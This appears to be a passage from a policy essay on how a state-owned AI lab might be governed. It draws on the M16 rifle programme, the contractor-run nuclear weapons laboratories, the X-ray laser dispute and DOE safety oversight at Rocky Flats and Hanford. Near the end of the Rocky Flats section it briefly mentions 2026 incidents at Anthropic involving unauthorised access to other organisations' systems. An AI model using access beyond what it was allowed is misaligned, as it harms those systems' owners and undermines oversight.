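The Army agreed to a one-time purchase of 85,000 AR-15s, which it named the M16, for its airborne, air assault and special forces units, but it continued to prefer its own designs. *The Army Small Arms Program* (U.S. Army, 1968), an appendix to the panel's report, describes an August 1964 briefing at which the Army Staff recommended that any further rifle orders be for the M14. The Secretary of the Army then asked for a study to support restarting M14 production.

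The Army was waiting for the Special Purpose Individual Weapon, which was meant to fire small darts and grenades. Springfield had one of the competing designs. From 1962 to 1966 the project made up almost all of the Army's small-arms research. In June 1964 officials expected to approve the weapon for service within a year, but by November the date had slipped to December 1967, and the Army never adopted it.

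That November the Army's head of research admitted that a "not invented here" attitude was a real problem, but denied that it explained the doubts about Stoner's rifles. Part of the record makes his denial hard to accept. Critics who complained that the M16 was not lethal enough at 600 to 900 metres were also proposing the Army's own new weapon, which had to be lethal only out to 400 metres.

This preference did the most damage by leading the Army to treat the M16 as a stopgap. The panel found that the Army did little formal testing of the rifle in 1963 and 1964 because it considered the M16 a limited, special-purpose weapon. When American combat troops went to Vietnam in 1965 and their commanders wanted more firepower, there was no time left for that testing, and the troops went to war with a rifle that had few improvements over the early prototypes.

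### Frankford and the change of powder

The M16's ammunition also started as a commercial product. Remington Arms had developed the cartridge for Armalite, and the 1963 military specification copied Remington's figures. It required a DuPont powder called IMR 4475, a muzzle velocity of 3,250 feet per second, plus or minus 40, and a chamber pressure of no more than 52,000 pounds per square inch.

No one could reliably meet all of these requirements at once in mass production. The Army wanted 150 million rounds that fiscal year, but when it asked for bids on one million in August 1963, both eligible manufacturers objected to parts of the specification. DuPont now said its powder could not meet the combined limits on speed and pressure.

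The Army couldn't simply accept a slower bullet, because the long-range helmet test depended on speed. Squires, drawing on Thomas McNaugher's history of the M16, explains that the committee in charge of the rifle wasn't free to relax the test. Colonel Yount, the Army's project manager, chaired the committee, which included all the services. McNamara, who believed the AR-15 was ready for mass production, had added to the pressure by ordering the services to make only absolutely necessary changes.

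The Munitions Command, Frankford's parent organisation, therefore looked for another powder and had two candidates tested at Aberdeen Proving Ground between 17 March and 10 April 1964. One was a newer DuPont powder, and the other was WC 846, a "ball" powder with round grains from the chemical company Olin Mathieson. Nobody at Aberdeen measured how fast the rifle fired with either powder. The Munitions Command judged both suitable, and in June the Army approved ball powder for the M16's cartridge.

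That omission mattered because the M16 uses gas from each shot to load the next. As the bullet travels up the barrel, some of the gas behind it escapes through a small hole called a port and flows back to drive the bolt, which opens, pulls out the empty case and loads another cartridge. Two powders can both produce acceptable pressure in the chamber but different pressures at the port, and so push the bolt with quite different force. Ball powder produced higher port pressure, which made the bolt move faster.

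Colt's, the company that had bought the manufacturing rights to the rifle, raised the problem in time. On 24 and 25 March, while the Aberdeen firings were still going on, its representative told Yount's committee that ball powder pushed the firing rate above the specified limit of 850 rounds a minute. That spring Colt's asked permission to deliver rifles that fired at up to 900, and the committee agreed without test evidence to support the change.

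Frankford later measured the effect itself, firing 12,000 rounds through each of six rifles in a test reported in early 1966. Ball powder produced a higher rate of fire, more malfunctions and more fouling (residue from burnt powder), though it wore the barrel less. Above 850 rounds a minute, the bolt failed much more often to stay open after the last shot. A faster bolt could also bounce as it closed, so that the next cartridge failed to fire. In a larger set of Army tests, the M16 fired at close to 960 rounds a minute and had 11.15 stoppages per 1,000 rounds. A nearly identical Colt's weapon with a heavier buffer, the part that absorbs the bolt's recoil, had 3.02.

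Frankford's staff had also issued warnings that others ignored, and they often had no power to make anyone fix the problems they found. In October 1964 they identified the hardness of the brass cartridge case as a cause of some malfunctions. The Army already controlled hardness in the NATO cartridge, but the M16's project manager saw no need to do the same, and nearly four years later the specification still didn't include a hardness requirement. Frankford also traced some of the fouling to calcium silicide, a compound in the primer that ignites the powder, and the Army banned it in February 1966.

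### Why the rifles jammed in Vietnam

By October 1966 soldiers were reporting so many malfunctions with the M16 that the Army's command in Vietnam asked for technical help. Visiting specialists found dirty chambers, worn parts, excessive oil and too few cleaning kits. Many officers and sergeants knew little about the rifle. The basic eight-hour course for soldiers leaving for Vietnam didn't require them to adjust their sights or fire on automatic. One brigade received its M16s ten days before it left.

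The most dangerous fault was an empty case stuck in the chamber, because a soldier often had to push it out with a cleaning rod. Corroded, pitted chambers, dirt and badly made cartridge cases were more likely to be the main causes than ball powder. In the Army's tests, this fault became less common after the switch to ball powder, apparently because the extra force helped pull the case out. A later inspection found that about 65% of the Marines' rifles were unserviceable because of pitting.

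Some of the neglect was basic. The rifle's designer and an Air Force unit had both pointed out that soldiers would need a special brush to clean the chamber. Yount passed this on in June 1963, but the Army didn't award a contract for the brushes until May 1966. The Army ran about 250 tests of the M16, but only two were in tropical conditions, although all of the rifle's combat use was in the tropics.

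Private companies also made mistakes. Stoner had changed the shape of the rifle's chamber, but nobody told Remington, whose cartridges then didn't fit properly and caused some of the faults in the 1963 tests. Colt's had pointed out the high firing rate, but with the Army's permission it kept testing new rifles with the older type of powder. It told officials that more than half of its rifles would fail if it had to use both types. The acceptance test was a written standard, but Colt's and the Army had agreed not to apply it to the ammunition soldiers were mostly using. Of the roughly 99 million rounds that troops in Vietnam had fired by September 1966, about 89 million contained the newer ball powder.

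### The two inquiries

In May 1967 a House subcommittee under Representative Richard Ichord began to investigate the rifle programme. Its members visited Vietnam in June. At least half of the men they interviewed there reported serious malfunctions, and about half wanted the M14 back. In October the subcommittee issued a report with 31 findings, in which it called the management of the programme "unbelievable" and concluded that the failure to correct the ammunition "borders on criminal negligence".

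The Army's panel answered each finding in 1968. It rejected the charge of negligence because it found no evidence that anyone had wilfully ignored the problem. It also disagreed that ball powder was the main cause of the trouble, since the powder had caused more stoppages but didn't explain the worst kind.

The Army nonetheless accepted about half of the findings, including some damning ones. It agreed that officials had known since March 1964 that ball powder raised the firing rate, had knowingly accepted rifles that would not pass the approved test, and had let bias get in the way of objective information. The panel also conceded that almost any outsider would probably have reached similarly critical conclusions about the Army's management. These admissions carry more weight than the panel's defences because the Army was judging itself.

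The repairs mostly worked. New rifles had the heavier buffer from December 1966 and chromium-plated chambers, which resist corrosion, from 1967. But the Army did its most thorough study of the buffer 17 months after approving it. Frankford had also recommended a third DuPont powder in May 1966. When a Defense Department group tested the M16 in Panama in January 1968, this powder contributed to malfunctions, apparently because the new buffer suited the stronger push of ball powder. The department suspended use of the DuPont powder in ordinary cartridges. Engineers had spent four years changing the rifle and its ammunition largely by trial and error, and until 1968 no one had fully studied how the two worked together.

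### Why the arsenals closed

McNamara announced the closure of Springfield in November 1964, and it shut in 1968, during the Vietnam War. Falling demand is a plausible reason for the announcement, because M14 production was ending and the Army expected to buy few other rifles. But it is a poor reason for going through with the closure, because the Army plainly needed rifle factories in 1968. Colt's had raised its output from 6,000 rifles a month to 50,000, and the Army had just hired General Motors and Harrington & Richardson to make more, though the panel saw little economic justification for those two contracts. By then, the Army no longer needed a factory to make Springfield's rifle, the M14.

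Springfield had already lost its lead when McNamara's decisions determined when it would close and added to the rush over the M16. The M14's long delays came before he took office. His critics could still blame centralisation. *Adapting to Flexible Response, 1960-1968* (Poole, 2013), an official history of weapons buying, describes how McNamara moved authority over major weapons from the armed services to his own office. In 1962 a reorganisation abolished the office of the Chief of Ordnance, which had run the arsenals. Ichord's subcommittee wondered whether this reorganisation had caused the M16's troubles, but an Army study found no substantial evidence that it had. The Vice Chief of Staff thought the old office would have made things worse because of its "traditional bias" against weapons it had not developed.

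Pay and the growth of contracting were problems at other federal laboratories too. In April 1962 David Bell, President Kennedy's budget director, delivered a review of government research contracts that became known as the Bell Report. It warned that federal laboratories were losing good people, partly because government contractors could pay them more. It accepted that contractors would do much of the research, but said officials should keep control of what the government bought and know enough to judge the results. The report also recommended better pay and more interesting work for government scientists. Congress passed a law that autumn to bring federal salaries closer to private ones.

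The M16 shows why Bell's concern about judgement mattered. The Army copied a commercial specification without checking that factories could meet it, then approved a powder without measuring its effect on the rifle. It is harder to show that low pay caused those mistakes, especially because Frankford's staff had spotted several of the problems. Government laboratories in general were also still useful. Project Hindsight, a Defense Department study from the mid-1960s, traced the research behind some twenty weapons and credited the government's own laboratories with a large share of the advances, though industry had contributed more. Frankford itself lasted until 1977, when the Army concentrated its weapons research at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey.

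Monopoly and resistance to outside ideas explain more of Springfield's decline than the other causes. Ordnance officers defended the same calibre for thirty years, partly to protect their tools and stocks, and the Army then put nearly all its research into one ambitious replacement. A state AI lab could make the same mistake if it built its computing centres and software around one way of training models and a better one appeared elsewhere. Private firms also stick with outdated methods, but their customers can leave, whereas soldiers could not. The AR-15 got its start only through the Air Force, which had its own budget. Kern (2006), in *The Influence of Organizational Culture on the Acquisition of the M16 Rifle*, argues that the clash between organisations eventually produced a good rifle.

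Squires accepts McNaugher's view that, once the Army had the M16, distaste for the rifle played only a minor part in the behaviour of Yount's committee, and that its members acted honourably under difficult constraints. Durham puts more weight on resistance to the rifle, because it cut short the development a new weapon would normally have had. The two views are compatible, since the committee may have done its honest best with a rifle that the Army had neglected before the war made it urgent.

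The Army was also judging the M16 while hoping that its own weapons would win. A government that trained its own AI models would be in a similar position if it could also restrict a competitor's, as the White House did with Fable 5 in 2026. Its officials might exaggerate the dangers of the rival model or overlook those of their own. Private ownership would not solve this, since Colt's also had reason to want its rifles to pass. The best check on the M16 was the Panama test, which Ichord's subcommittee had demanded from an organisation independent of the programme. The test confirmed that the new buffer and chamber helped, and it exposed the trouble with Frankford's latest powder, but it came nearly three years after the first American combat units had arrived in Vietnam.

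## Los Alamos and Livermore: owned by the state, run by contractors

The Army staffed Springfield and Frankford with its own employees. For the atomic bomb, it built and funded a laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, in 1943, but the University of California employed the scientists. The Department of Energy still uses this arrangement at Los Alamos and at its other nuclear design laboratory, in Livermore, California.

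### What the government owns and what it can order

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that oversees nuclear weapons work, holds the contracts for both laboratories. Its plan for evaluating the work at Los Alamos (NNSA, 2024) describes the laboratory as government property that a company called Triad National Security manages and operates. Triad has three members: the University of California, the Texas A&M University System and Battelle, a non-profit research organisation.

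The contract, NNSA's *Solicitation, Offer and Award*, makes the scientists employees of Triad, not the government. Triad carries few of the risks of a normal business because the government reimburses its allowable costs and protects it against legal claims from nuclear accidents and other unusually hazardous work. Under the department's standard clauses, the government owns the data and software that an operator first produces under its contract, although the operator can often claim copyright or keep a patent. Model weights would most naturally count as data or software, so a government using these clauses would own them from the start.

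NNSA keeps a field office of federal officials at Los Alamos, and Triad must give them complete access to its buildings, information and staff. NNSA alone decides how closely to oversee Triad. It can give parts of the work to another contractor and impose its own evaluation criteria if the two sides can't agree on them. Triad may propose replacing one of the department's rules with a commercial standard, but NNSA must approve the change first.

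The contracting officer, the federal official who administers the contract, can order Triad to stop any or all of its work for 90 days. The officer must then lift the order or end the part of the contract it covers, unless both sides agree to a longer stop. If there is imminent danger, any federal or Triad employee can tell Triad to stop immediately. Hastings-Woodhouse proposed giving the technical staff of a national AI project a power similar to this ordinary contract term.

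No regulator has this much power over a private AI company in 2026. But NNSA is the customer as well as the overseer, so an official who stops production of weapon parts delays work that their own agency is waiting for.

### The yearly grade

The government pays Triad's costs plus a fee, which NNSA set for each year when it awarded the contract in 2018. In fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), Triad received a fixed $22.3 million and could earn up to $28.5 million more for good performance.

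NNSA issues a plan before the year begins, gives Triad feedback twice a year and reads Triad's assessment of itself. One NNSA official then decides the fee. Triad can ask for a meeting with that official, but the decision is the government's alone. NNSA's *Triad National Security, LLC Performance Evaluation Report* (2025) gives these scores:

| Goal | Share of the performance fee | Score for 2025 |
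|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 35% | 90% |
| Global nuclear security | 10% | 93% |
| Science and technology | 10% | 98% |
| Operations, including safety and security | 15% | 85% |
| Construction and infrastructure | 15% | 75% |
| Leadership | 15% | 93% |

The overall score was 89%, or "Very Good". NNSA praised Triad for delivering a plutonium core for a new warhead almost three months early. It also found that Triad had completed only five of ten planned experiments at a major weapons test facility, and that many construction projects were late and over budget. Safety programmes looked robust as written, but workers applied them inconsistently, and the site had many incidents, including electric shocks. Triad was also slow to tell the field office about some problems, such as drones flying over the site.

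The operations goal covers safety and security along with finance, legal work, computing and purchasing. It was worth about $4.3 million, of which Triad lost roughly $640,000. NNSA put about $4.2 billion into the contract in the same year. Such a small deduction seems unlikely to change how anyone handles dangerous material. A serious accident can also limit the overall rating, which is a bigger threat, but in an ordinary year Triad can expect most of the money. *Fiscal Year (FY) 2024 Award Fee Determination* (Robbins, 2024) puts Triad's total for the previous year at $50.4 million out of a possible $52.9 million, including fees from work for other organisations.

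Losing the contract would hurt much more. Triad's contract ran for five years, with five one-year extensions that NNSA could grant. According to GovCon Wire's *NNSA Extends Triad National Security's Los Alamos Lab O&M Contract Period*, NNSA granted all five together, extending the contract to October 2028. NNSA cited Triad's performance and price, but by granting the extensions together it gave up five chances to refuse one.

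### Three operators at Los Alamos

When the University of California took on the contract to run Los Alamos in 1943, most of its officials did not know what the laboratory was for. The university treated the work as a public service and ran the laboratory alone for more than sixty years. After a series of security and management scandals, the Energy Secretary announced in 2003 that others could compete for the contract.

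In June 2006 a for-profit company, Los Alamos National Security, took over Los Alamos. Its members were the university, the engineering firm Bechtel and two other companies. A very similar partnership took over Livermore in October 2007. The department hoped that industrial managers would bring discipline and that a large fee would hold their attention. The university had earned about $8 million a year at Los Alamos, while the new company could earn up to $79 million.

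Other costs rose too. The new company had to pay a New Mexico tax that the university had been exempt from. Livermore laid off about 440 permanent employees in 2008, when it had to cover fees and other new expenses on a tight budget.

Reviewers found little sign that the larger fee had improved management. A National Research Council committee reported in 2012 that the laboratories' science was still good, and it blamed the staff's discontent more on a broken relationship with NNSA than on the change of contractor. Two years later, a congressional panel led by Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, and the retired admiral Richard Mies recommended replacing performance fees with fixed ones because it thought performance fees encouraged managers to chase short-term targets.

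The new company's worst failure was in basic operations, where industrial managers were supposed to help most. In February 2014 a drum of waste packed at Los Alamos burst in an underground repository. NNSA cut that year's fee to about $6 million, out of a possible $63 million. It reduced even the fixed fee and took back an extension the company had already earned, according to a notice among the contract documents listed on its *Los Alamos National Laboratory* page. The company lost the laboratory when its contract ended in 2018. The prospect of such penalties had not prevented the accident.

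Triad's appointment put non-profit organisations back in charge. The fee it can earn started at about $41 million in the first year and will reach $54 million in the last, excluding work for other organisations. That is well below the 2006 maximum but still several times what the university once received. Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Management Program Moves Ahead Without Protests* reports that the university was a leading partner in the company that replaced it and then a main partner in Triad. Few organisations can run a nuclear weapons laboratory, so even a dismissed operator can return with new partners.

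Livermore still has a for-profit operator, which allows a rough comparison with Triad. NNSA's *Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC Performance Evaluation Report* (2025) gave the operator 91%, two points more than Triad received. The sites do different work and NNSA is both grader and customer, so the gap is very weak evidence about whether profit makes a laboratory better or worse.

### Trust and paperwork

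Congress created a commission in 2014 to study all 17 of the department's laboratories, most of which do civilian science. Its *Executive Report* (Glauthier, Cohon and colleagues, 2015) called the laboratories national assets that had not realised their full potential. The main problem it found was a loss of trust. Under the original arrangement, the government decided what research it needed and the laboratories decided how to do it. Officials had since drifted into approving individual decisions instead of judging results, a practice the commission called transactional oversight.

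The Los Alamos contract still has examples of this, such as the rule that Triad must get federal approval before spending more than $100,000 on a conference of its own. A rule like that takes up scientists' time without preventing dangerous experiments.

The commission wanted officials to rely more on each operator's own system for finding and reporting its problems. In return, the laboratories would have to be open about what they found. The department accepted most of the commission's 36 recommendations (Department of Energy, 2016). Ambrose (2016), in *DOE Responds to Commission Finding Dysfunctional Relationship Between Department and National Labs*, described the report as the latest in a long series to find the same problem, which suggests that earlier reforms had not lasted.

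The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, disagreed. Its *Energy Lab Commission Appeals for More Trust, Less Oversight* accepted that red tape might be hurting some laboratories but argued that recent events showed others still needed robust supervision, pointing to the weapons laboratories. According to E&E News, the commission's leaders drew a similar distinction, testifying that relations were less "broken" at the laboratories under the department's Office of Science. Those laboratories mostly use the same kind of contract, so the contract alone can't explain the mistrust.

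A decade later, Los Alamos was still not ready for the commission's remedy. NNSA found in 2025 that Triad's system for checking itself did not consistently produce information officials could rely on. Relaxing oversight before that system works would leave officials dependent on the operator's unverified claims.

The main recent change is that NNSA plans to hold a competition for one of its sites every two years, which it expects will attract more bidders. To fit this timetable, it extended Livermore's contract in 2025 without inviting other bids. The operator that took over Livermore in 2007 has therefore kept it without competing again.

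### Why there are two laboratories

The physicist Edward Teller left Los Alamos in 1951, convinced that it was moving too slowly on the hydrogen bomb. Teller and Ernest Lawrence, who ran the university's Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, wanted a rival laboratory and had allies in Congress and the Air Force. Scientific advisers to the Atomic Energy Commission, which then controlled nuclear weapons work, feared that a second laboratory would divide scarce talent, but the commission opened Livermore in September 1952.

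The advisers looked right at first. Los Alamos tested the first full-scale hydrogen device two months later without Livermore's help, and Livermore's first test, in 1953, failed so badly that it left much of the test tower standing. But in 1956, Livermore offered the Navy a small, powerful warhead for its planned Polaris submarine missile, when Los Alamos was promising less, and won the work. Unlike the private company that overtook Springfield, Livermore was a competitor the government had created.

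The two laboratories now spend more of their effort checking each other than competing. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, so designers can't settle an argument with a full test. Each type of warhead has a home laboratory, which takes sample warheads apart, runs smaller experiments and simulates the explosion on supercomputers. Specialists from the other laboratory review the evidence and can run their own calculations with separately developed computer codes, which reduces the risk that both groups make the same mistake.

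Each year the directors of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia (a third laboratory, which designs the non-nuclear parts) assess the weapons and report whether a nuclear test is needed. The law requires each director to have a "red team" of experts challenge the assessments, including those of the other laboratories. The secretaries of defence and energy can add comments to the directors' reports but must send them to the president unchanged, so neither department can remove a director's written doubts.

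A National Academies committee concluded in 2015 that this peer review was healthy but that competition to design complete weapons had withered. The rival laboratories also depend on each other. Livermore is designing the W87-1 warhead, for example, and Los Alamos makes its plutonium cores. The University of California has helped to run both laboratories throughout their history, so their independence comes from having separate directors, staff and methods.

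### The X-ray laser

In the 1980s Livermore scientists hoped to build an X-ray weapon by surrounding a nuclear bomb with thin rods. When the bomb exploded, the rods would emit beams of X-rays at enemy missiles in the instant before the blast destroyed the rods. In *The History of the X-ray Laser*, Hecht places the idea within "Star Wars", President Reagan's missile defence programme, which he calls one of the wildest schemes the government ever pursued.

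On 22 December 1983 Teller wrote to George Keyworth, the president's science adviser, that measurements from a nuclear test were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions. Teller also thought the laser was ready for engineering. Roy Woodruff, the head of nuclear design at Livermore, considered this premature and drafted a correction within a week. Livermore's director, Roger Batzel, preferred that Woodruff not send it, and Woodruff didn't. Batzel later told Congress's auditors that Keyworth was a physicist who knew Teller was a "technical optimist", according to GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988).

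A year later Teller wrote to Paul Nitze, the chief arms negotiator, about a much brighter version that existed mainly as a theory. He suggested that a device the size of an executive desk could shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force. Woodruff's draft reply called this "Not impossible, but very unlikely." Batzel again preferred that Woodruff not send the letter, because it discussed funding outside the normal budget process.

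Woodruff did see Nitze for about two hours and went through Teller's letter in detail, but left nothing in writing. He never got to present his views to CIA director William Casey. Teller's colleague Lowell Wood had briefed Casey in April 1985, partly on test results that Livermore later found to be wrong.

Woodruff resigned as an associate director that October. His charges became public in 1987, when the Los Angeles Times article *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says* reported his claim that Batzel knew Teller's information was inaccurate. Woodruff said the laboratory had relegated him to entry-level status. The university then promised him a suitable job, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Congress Probes Report That Teller Gave Misleading 'Star Wars' Data*.

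The auditors also found that Livermore's managers, including Woodruff, had made claims similar to most of those he attacked. In a January 1984 memo, he had described two of Teller's three measurements as being in "excellent quantitative agreement" with predictions, though he warned that the feasibility of a weapon remained unknown. The auditors did not try to decide who was right about the physics, and the Livermore scientists they interviewed disagreed with one another. The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989) notes that GAO later refused a congressman's demand to retract the report.

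The Department of Energy assigned its own inquiry to a former president of Sandia and a former director of Livermore, neither of whom was much of an outsider. They found that Teller and Wood had been optimistic but had spoken for themselves. The former Sandia president also concluded that Batzel had acted within his authority when he asked Woodruff not to put his objections in writing.

A second laboratory did help with the science. Press reports in 1985 credited physicists at Los Alamos with spotting that the test instruments could exaggerate the laser's brightness. But Los Alamos staff had also helped to write an optimistic 1984 plan for the programme, and nobody had the job of taking a rival's doubts to Nitze or Casey. Outside auditors who looked into the reported instrument problem found no apparent basis for questioning the programme's claims of success, according to GAO's *SDI Program*,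 a summary of their 1986 review. Further tests then exposed more of the problems. The government cut the budget sharply in 1988 and cancelled the last planned test in 1992, according to the blog article *Project Excalibur* (2019).

### The National Ignition Facility

Livermore's other major laser project, the National Ignition Facility (NIF), eventually worked. It fires 192 laser beams at a target containing a tiny capsule of hydrogen, to make the atoms fuse as they do in a hydrogen bomb. Weapons scientists wanted it partly to make up for the end of nuclear tests. They defined ignition as the point at which fusion releases more energy than the lasers deliver.

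Los Alamos had tried a different kind of laser, called Antares. GAO's *Nuclear Science* (1990) explains that its long-wavelength light produced electrons that heated the fuel too early and prevented fusion. The department ended the programme in 1985. Livermore was working with shorter wavelengths, so the government still had another approach to pursue after dropping the failed one.

NIF itself had no such competitor, and its managers badly underestimated its cost and how long it would take. The original plan was to finish it in 2002 for a little over $1 billion. By 2000 the estimate had risen to $3.3 billion, with completion in 2008, according to Laser Focus World's *Government officials still arguing over National Ignition Facility price tag* (2000), and GAO doubted even those figures. Citing the auditors' work, the advocacy group Taxpayers for Common Sense accused officials at the department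 and the laboratory of knowingly playing down technical problems and of fudging an outside evaluation to make it more favourable. The people who reported on NIF's progress also needed Congress to keep paying for it.

Livermore finished NIF in 2009 and aimed for ignition by 2012, but missed that target. In 2016 a government review questioned whether the existing machine would ever achieve it. NIF reached ignition on 5 December 2022, producing 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light. In 2025 a shot produced 8.6 megajoules from slightly more laser energy, according to NNSA. The lasers still draw far more energy from the grid than the fusion produces.

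NIF shows that a contractor-operated laboratory can do something nobody had done before. But it had time that a frontier AI lab would not have, because few rivals were close and the government kept paying for a decade after the first target date.

### What an AI lab could borrow

The contract would solve one problem the Bell Report identified, because an operator can pay scientists more than the civil service does. But NNSA approves the pay of Triad's key managers, and a government-wide ceiling limits how much NNSA will reimburse for senior executives' pay. Unlike weapons designers, who have no private employer in their field, AI researchers can also choose among several very rich ones.

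A state-owned AI lab would need to protect scientific independence more strongly than the Los Alamos contract does. Triad's scientists may publish and take part in open debate, subject to secrecy rules and other restrictions. Livermore had similar traditions, but Woodruff's letters still went unsent. Teller could write to the president's advisers as an individual, while Woodruff, who was responsible for the programme, had to consider his director's wishes. The AI lab could let technical managers send written objections directly to an outside board, without giving its director the right to hold them back.

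A second laboratory is the most promising feature to copy. Its staff would train models themselves, so they would know where another lab's evaluation was likely to be weak. They would need access to the first lab's weights and unedited test results, their own testing methods, and a director who signed a separate judgement. METR's reviewers have had only some of these things at Anthropic. The second lab would be expensive because it would need a model comparable to the first lab's. Without one, its reviewers might miss dangers that appear only at the frontier. Both labs would also depend on the same government for money, and both might gain from an optimistic account of what AI could do.

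The weapons laboratories have one customer and no commercial rival in their main business. If Los Alamos stops work on a warhead, no American company can sell the Pentagon a riskier one instead. A public AI lab with private competitors could lose customers to a riskier model if it stopped work on its own.

For a related reason, Daniel Poneman, a former deputy energy secretary, argues against simply copying the Manhattan Project. In *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*, he argues that the leading developers, investment and intellectual property in AI are mostly private. The Energy Department's laboratories have traditionally developed supercomputers in six-year cycles, while Nvidia and AMD were moving to a new AI chip every year.

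Poneman would still use the laboratories, because they have decades of experience keeping secrets and can work for competitors without passing information between them. Idaho National Laboratory already does this for companies developing rival nuclear reactors, keeping its teams of scientists separate. A national laboratory could examine private AI models in the same way. It would need much less computing than a lab that trained its own models, but it could not make a company act on its findings unless Congress gave someone the authority to require it.

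## Who regulates the regulator: nuclear safety at the Department of Energy

The Department of Energy writes and enforces most of the nuclear safety rules for its own weapons sites. Contractors run the sites, including Los Alamos, and the department can cut their fees or stop their work. But no outside agency licenses the work with plutonium or has general authority to halt it. A state-owned AI lab could easily end up with the same arrangement, and the long record of the weapons sites is evidence of how well it works.

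### One agency with two jobs

The arrangement dates from the Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress created in 1946 to take over the wartime bomb programme from the Army. The commission owned the weapons sites and decided how safe they had to be. In 1954 Congress let private companies build nuclear power plants, and told the commission both to encourage the new industry and to license and inspect it. The commission put its inspectors under a separate director in 1961, but the same five commissioners remained in charge of both jobs.

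In public hearings that began in 1972, some of the Atomic Energy Commission's own experts expressed doubt that the emergency cooling systems in new power plants would work. It also emerged that the commission had tried to hide such doubts. Congress abolished the commission two years later. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and nuclear power development to a separate agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy (Rothwell 1992, *Can Nuclear Power Compete*).

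The weapons sites went to the development agency. Congress had been responding to complaints about civilian power, and the old commission had never licensed its own weapons work, which was secret. The NRC got authority over only a few of the new agency's facilities, such as long-term stores for the most radioactive waste. From 1975, a company that made plutonium bomb parts answered to the agency that had ordered them, while a company that generated electricity from uranium needed a licence from the NRC.

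### Rocky Flats

The Rocky Flats plant, about 16 miles from central Denver, began making plutonium cores for nuclear weapons in 1952. Dow Chemical ran it until 1975, when Rockwell International took over. Plutonium shavings can catch fire on their own in air, and on 11 September 1957 some did inside a glovebox, a sealed cabinet that workers reach into through built-in gloves. The fire burned through the filters that cleaned the building's exhaust, and plutonium escaped through the stack. The Atomic Energy Commission told the public very little about the fire.

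A larger fire on 11 May 1969 spread through two connected buildings and nearly broke through the roof, which would have released far more plutonium. Firefighters had to use water, even though water can help start a nuclear chain reaction in plutonium.

After this fire, Edward Martell, a chemist at a research centre in Boulder, tested soil outside the plant and found plutonium. The commission's scientists confirmed the finding but traced most of the plutonium to drums of contaminated oil rather than the fire. Thousands of these drums had stood outdoors for about a decade, leaking into soil that the wind then carried off the site. Unlike the plant's neighbours, its managers had known about the leaks.

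The Department of Energy did catch some problems itself. In October 1988 it closed one of the main plutonium buildings after three people, including a department inspector, were exposed to contamination. But a 1986 internal memo had already described some of the plant's waste facilities as illegal, and the plant had kept operating.

On 6 June 1989 more than 70 agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) raided Rocky Flats. They suspected Rockwell of burning hazardous waste illegally and discharging pollutants into local creeks. Prosecutors never proved the most alarming allegation, that the company had secretly run a closed incinerator at night. In March 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty to ten charges under waste and water laws, five of them felonies, and agreed to pay $18.5 million. It maintained that the department had known about its practices. Members of the grand jury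 also wanted to charge individuals, including department employees, but the prosecutors refused.

The agents could act only because a federal judge in Tennessee had ruled five years earlier, in 1984, that the national hazardous waste law applied to the department's weapons plants. The law covered solvents and other chemicals, even when mixed with plutonium, but the plutonium itself remained under the department's own rules. Prosecutors could therefore pursue Rockwell for mishandling waste, but not for the risk of another fire at the plutonium plant.

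Fining the government itself was harder. In April 1992, in a case about a uranium plant at Fernald, Ohio, the Supreme Court ruled that states could not fine federal facilities for past violations of the main water pollution and hazardous waste laws. That October, Congress reversed the part of the ruling on hazardous waste.

The department suspended plutonium work at Rocky Flats in late 1989 because of safety problems, and the plant never made another core. The cleanup took until 2005 and cost about $7 billion.

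Prosecutors would have fewer general laws to use against a state AI lab. The closest equivalent to the waste law might be the federal computer hacking statute, since some of the 2026 incidents at Anthropic involved unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. But that statute exempts lawfully authorised work by intelligence agencies, which might well be among a state lab's users.

### Hanford

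The reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, made plutonium from 1944 to 1987. Secrecy did more harm there than at Rocky Flats because it hid radioactive releases for so long. In its early years, the site released roughly 700,000 curies of radioactive iodine, which collects in the thyroid gland. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power plant released about 15 curies. Some of Hanford's iodine came from a deliberate release in December 1949, which the military wanted so it could test ways to detect Soviet plutonium production.

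People living downwind learned the scale of this only in 1986, when the department published about 19,000 pages of old records under pressure from journalists and local campaigners. A federally funded study of 3,440 people later found no more thyroid disease among those with higher estimated doses. But nobody could have known that in the 1940s, and residents had no chance to protect themselves.

Hanford also has 177 underground tanks, which held some 56 million gallons of waste, and about a third of the tanks probably leaked. A 1989 agreement between the department, the EPA and Washington state sets legally binding cleanup deadlines. The department has missed many of them, and the state has repeatedly gone to court or renegotiated. The plant for turning the waste into glass began treating the less radioactive part only in October 2025. Washington state could make the department explain its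 delays to a judge, but it couldn't make a difficult plant work, and it couldn't close the site because the main work left there is the cleanup.

### A board that can only recommend

By the late 1980s the problems at the weapons sites had become a national scandal, and in September 1988 Congress responded by creating the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB). *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026), a presentation by a senior department official, attributes the Board's creation to growing concern about how well the department was protecting workers and the public. It also quotes the law's description of the Energy Secretary as both "operator and regulator" of the sites. The Secretary kept both roles after the Board was created.

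The Board should have five members, all nuclear safety experts whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. Its staff can enter the defence nuclear sites, read internal documents, interview employees and station inspectors permanently at the largest sites. The Board can hold hearings, issue subpoenas and require reports from the department, but it has no authority over the Navy's reactors.

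The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's most important power is to issue formal recommendations to the Secretary of Energy. The Secretary must publicly accept or reject each one and publish a plan for carrying out those accepted. If the Board finds an imminent or severe threat, it also sends its recommendation to the president. But it cannot fine anyone, license a building or shut a site. Congress wanted the Secretary to remain responsible for the supply of nuclear weapons, which an outside body could have interrupted by closing the only plutonium plant.

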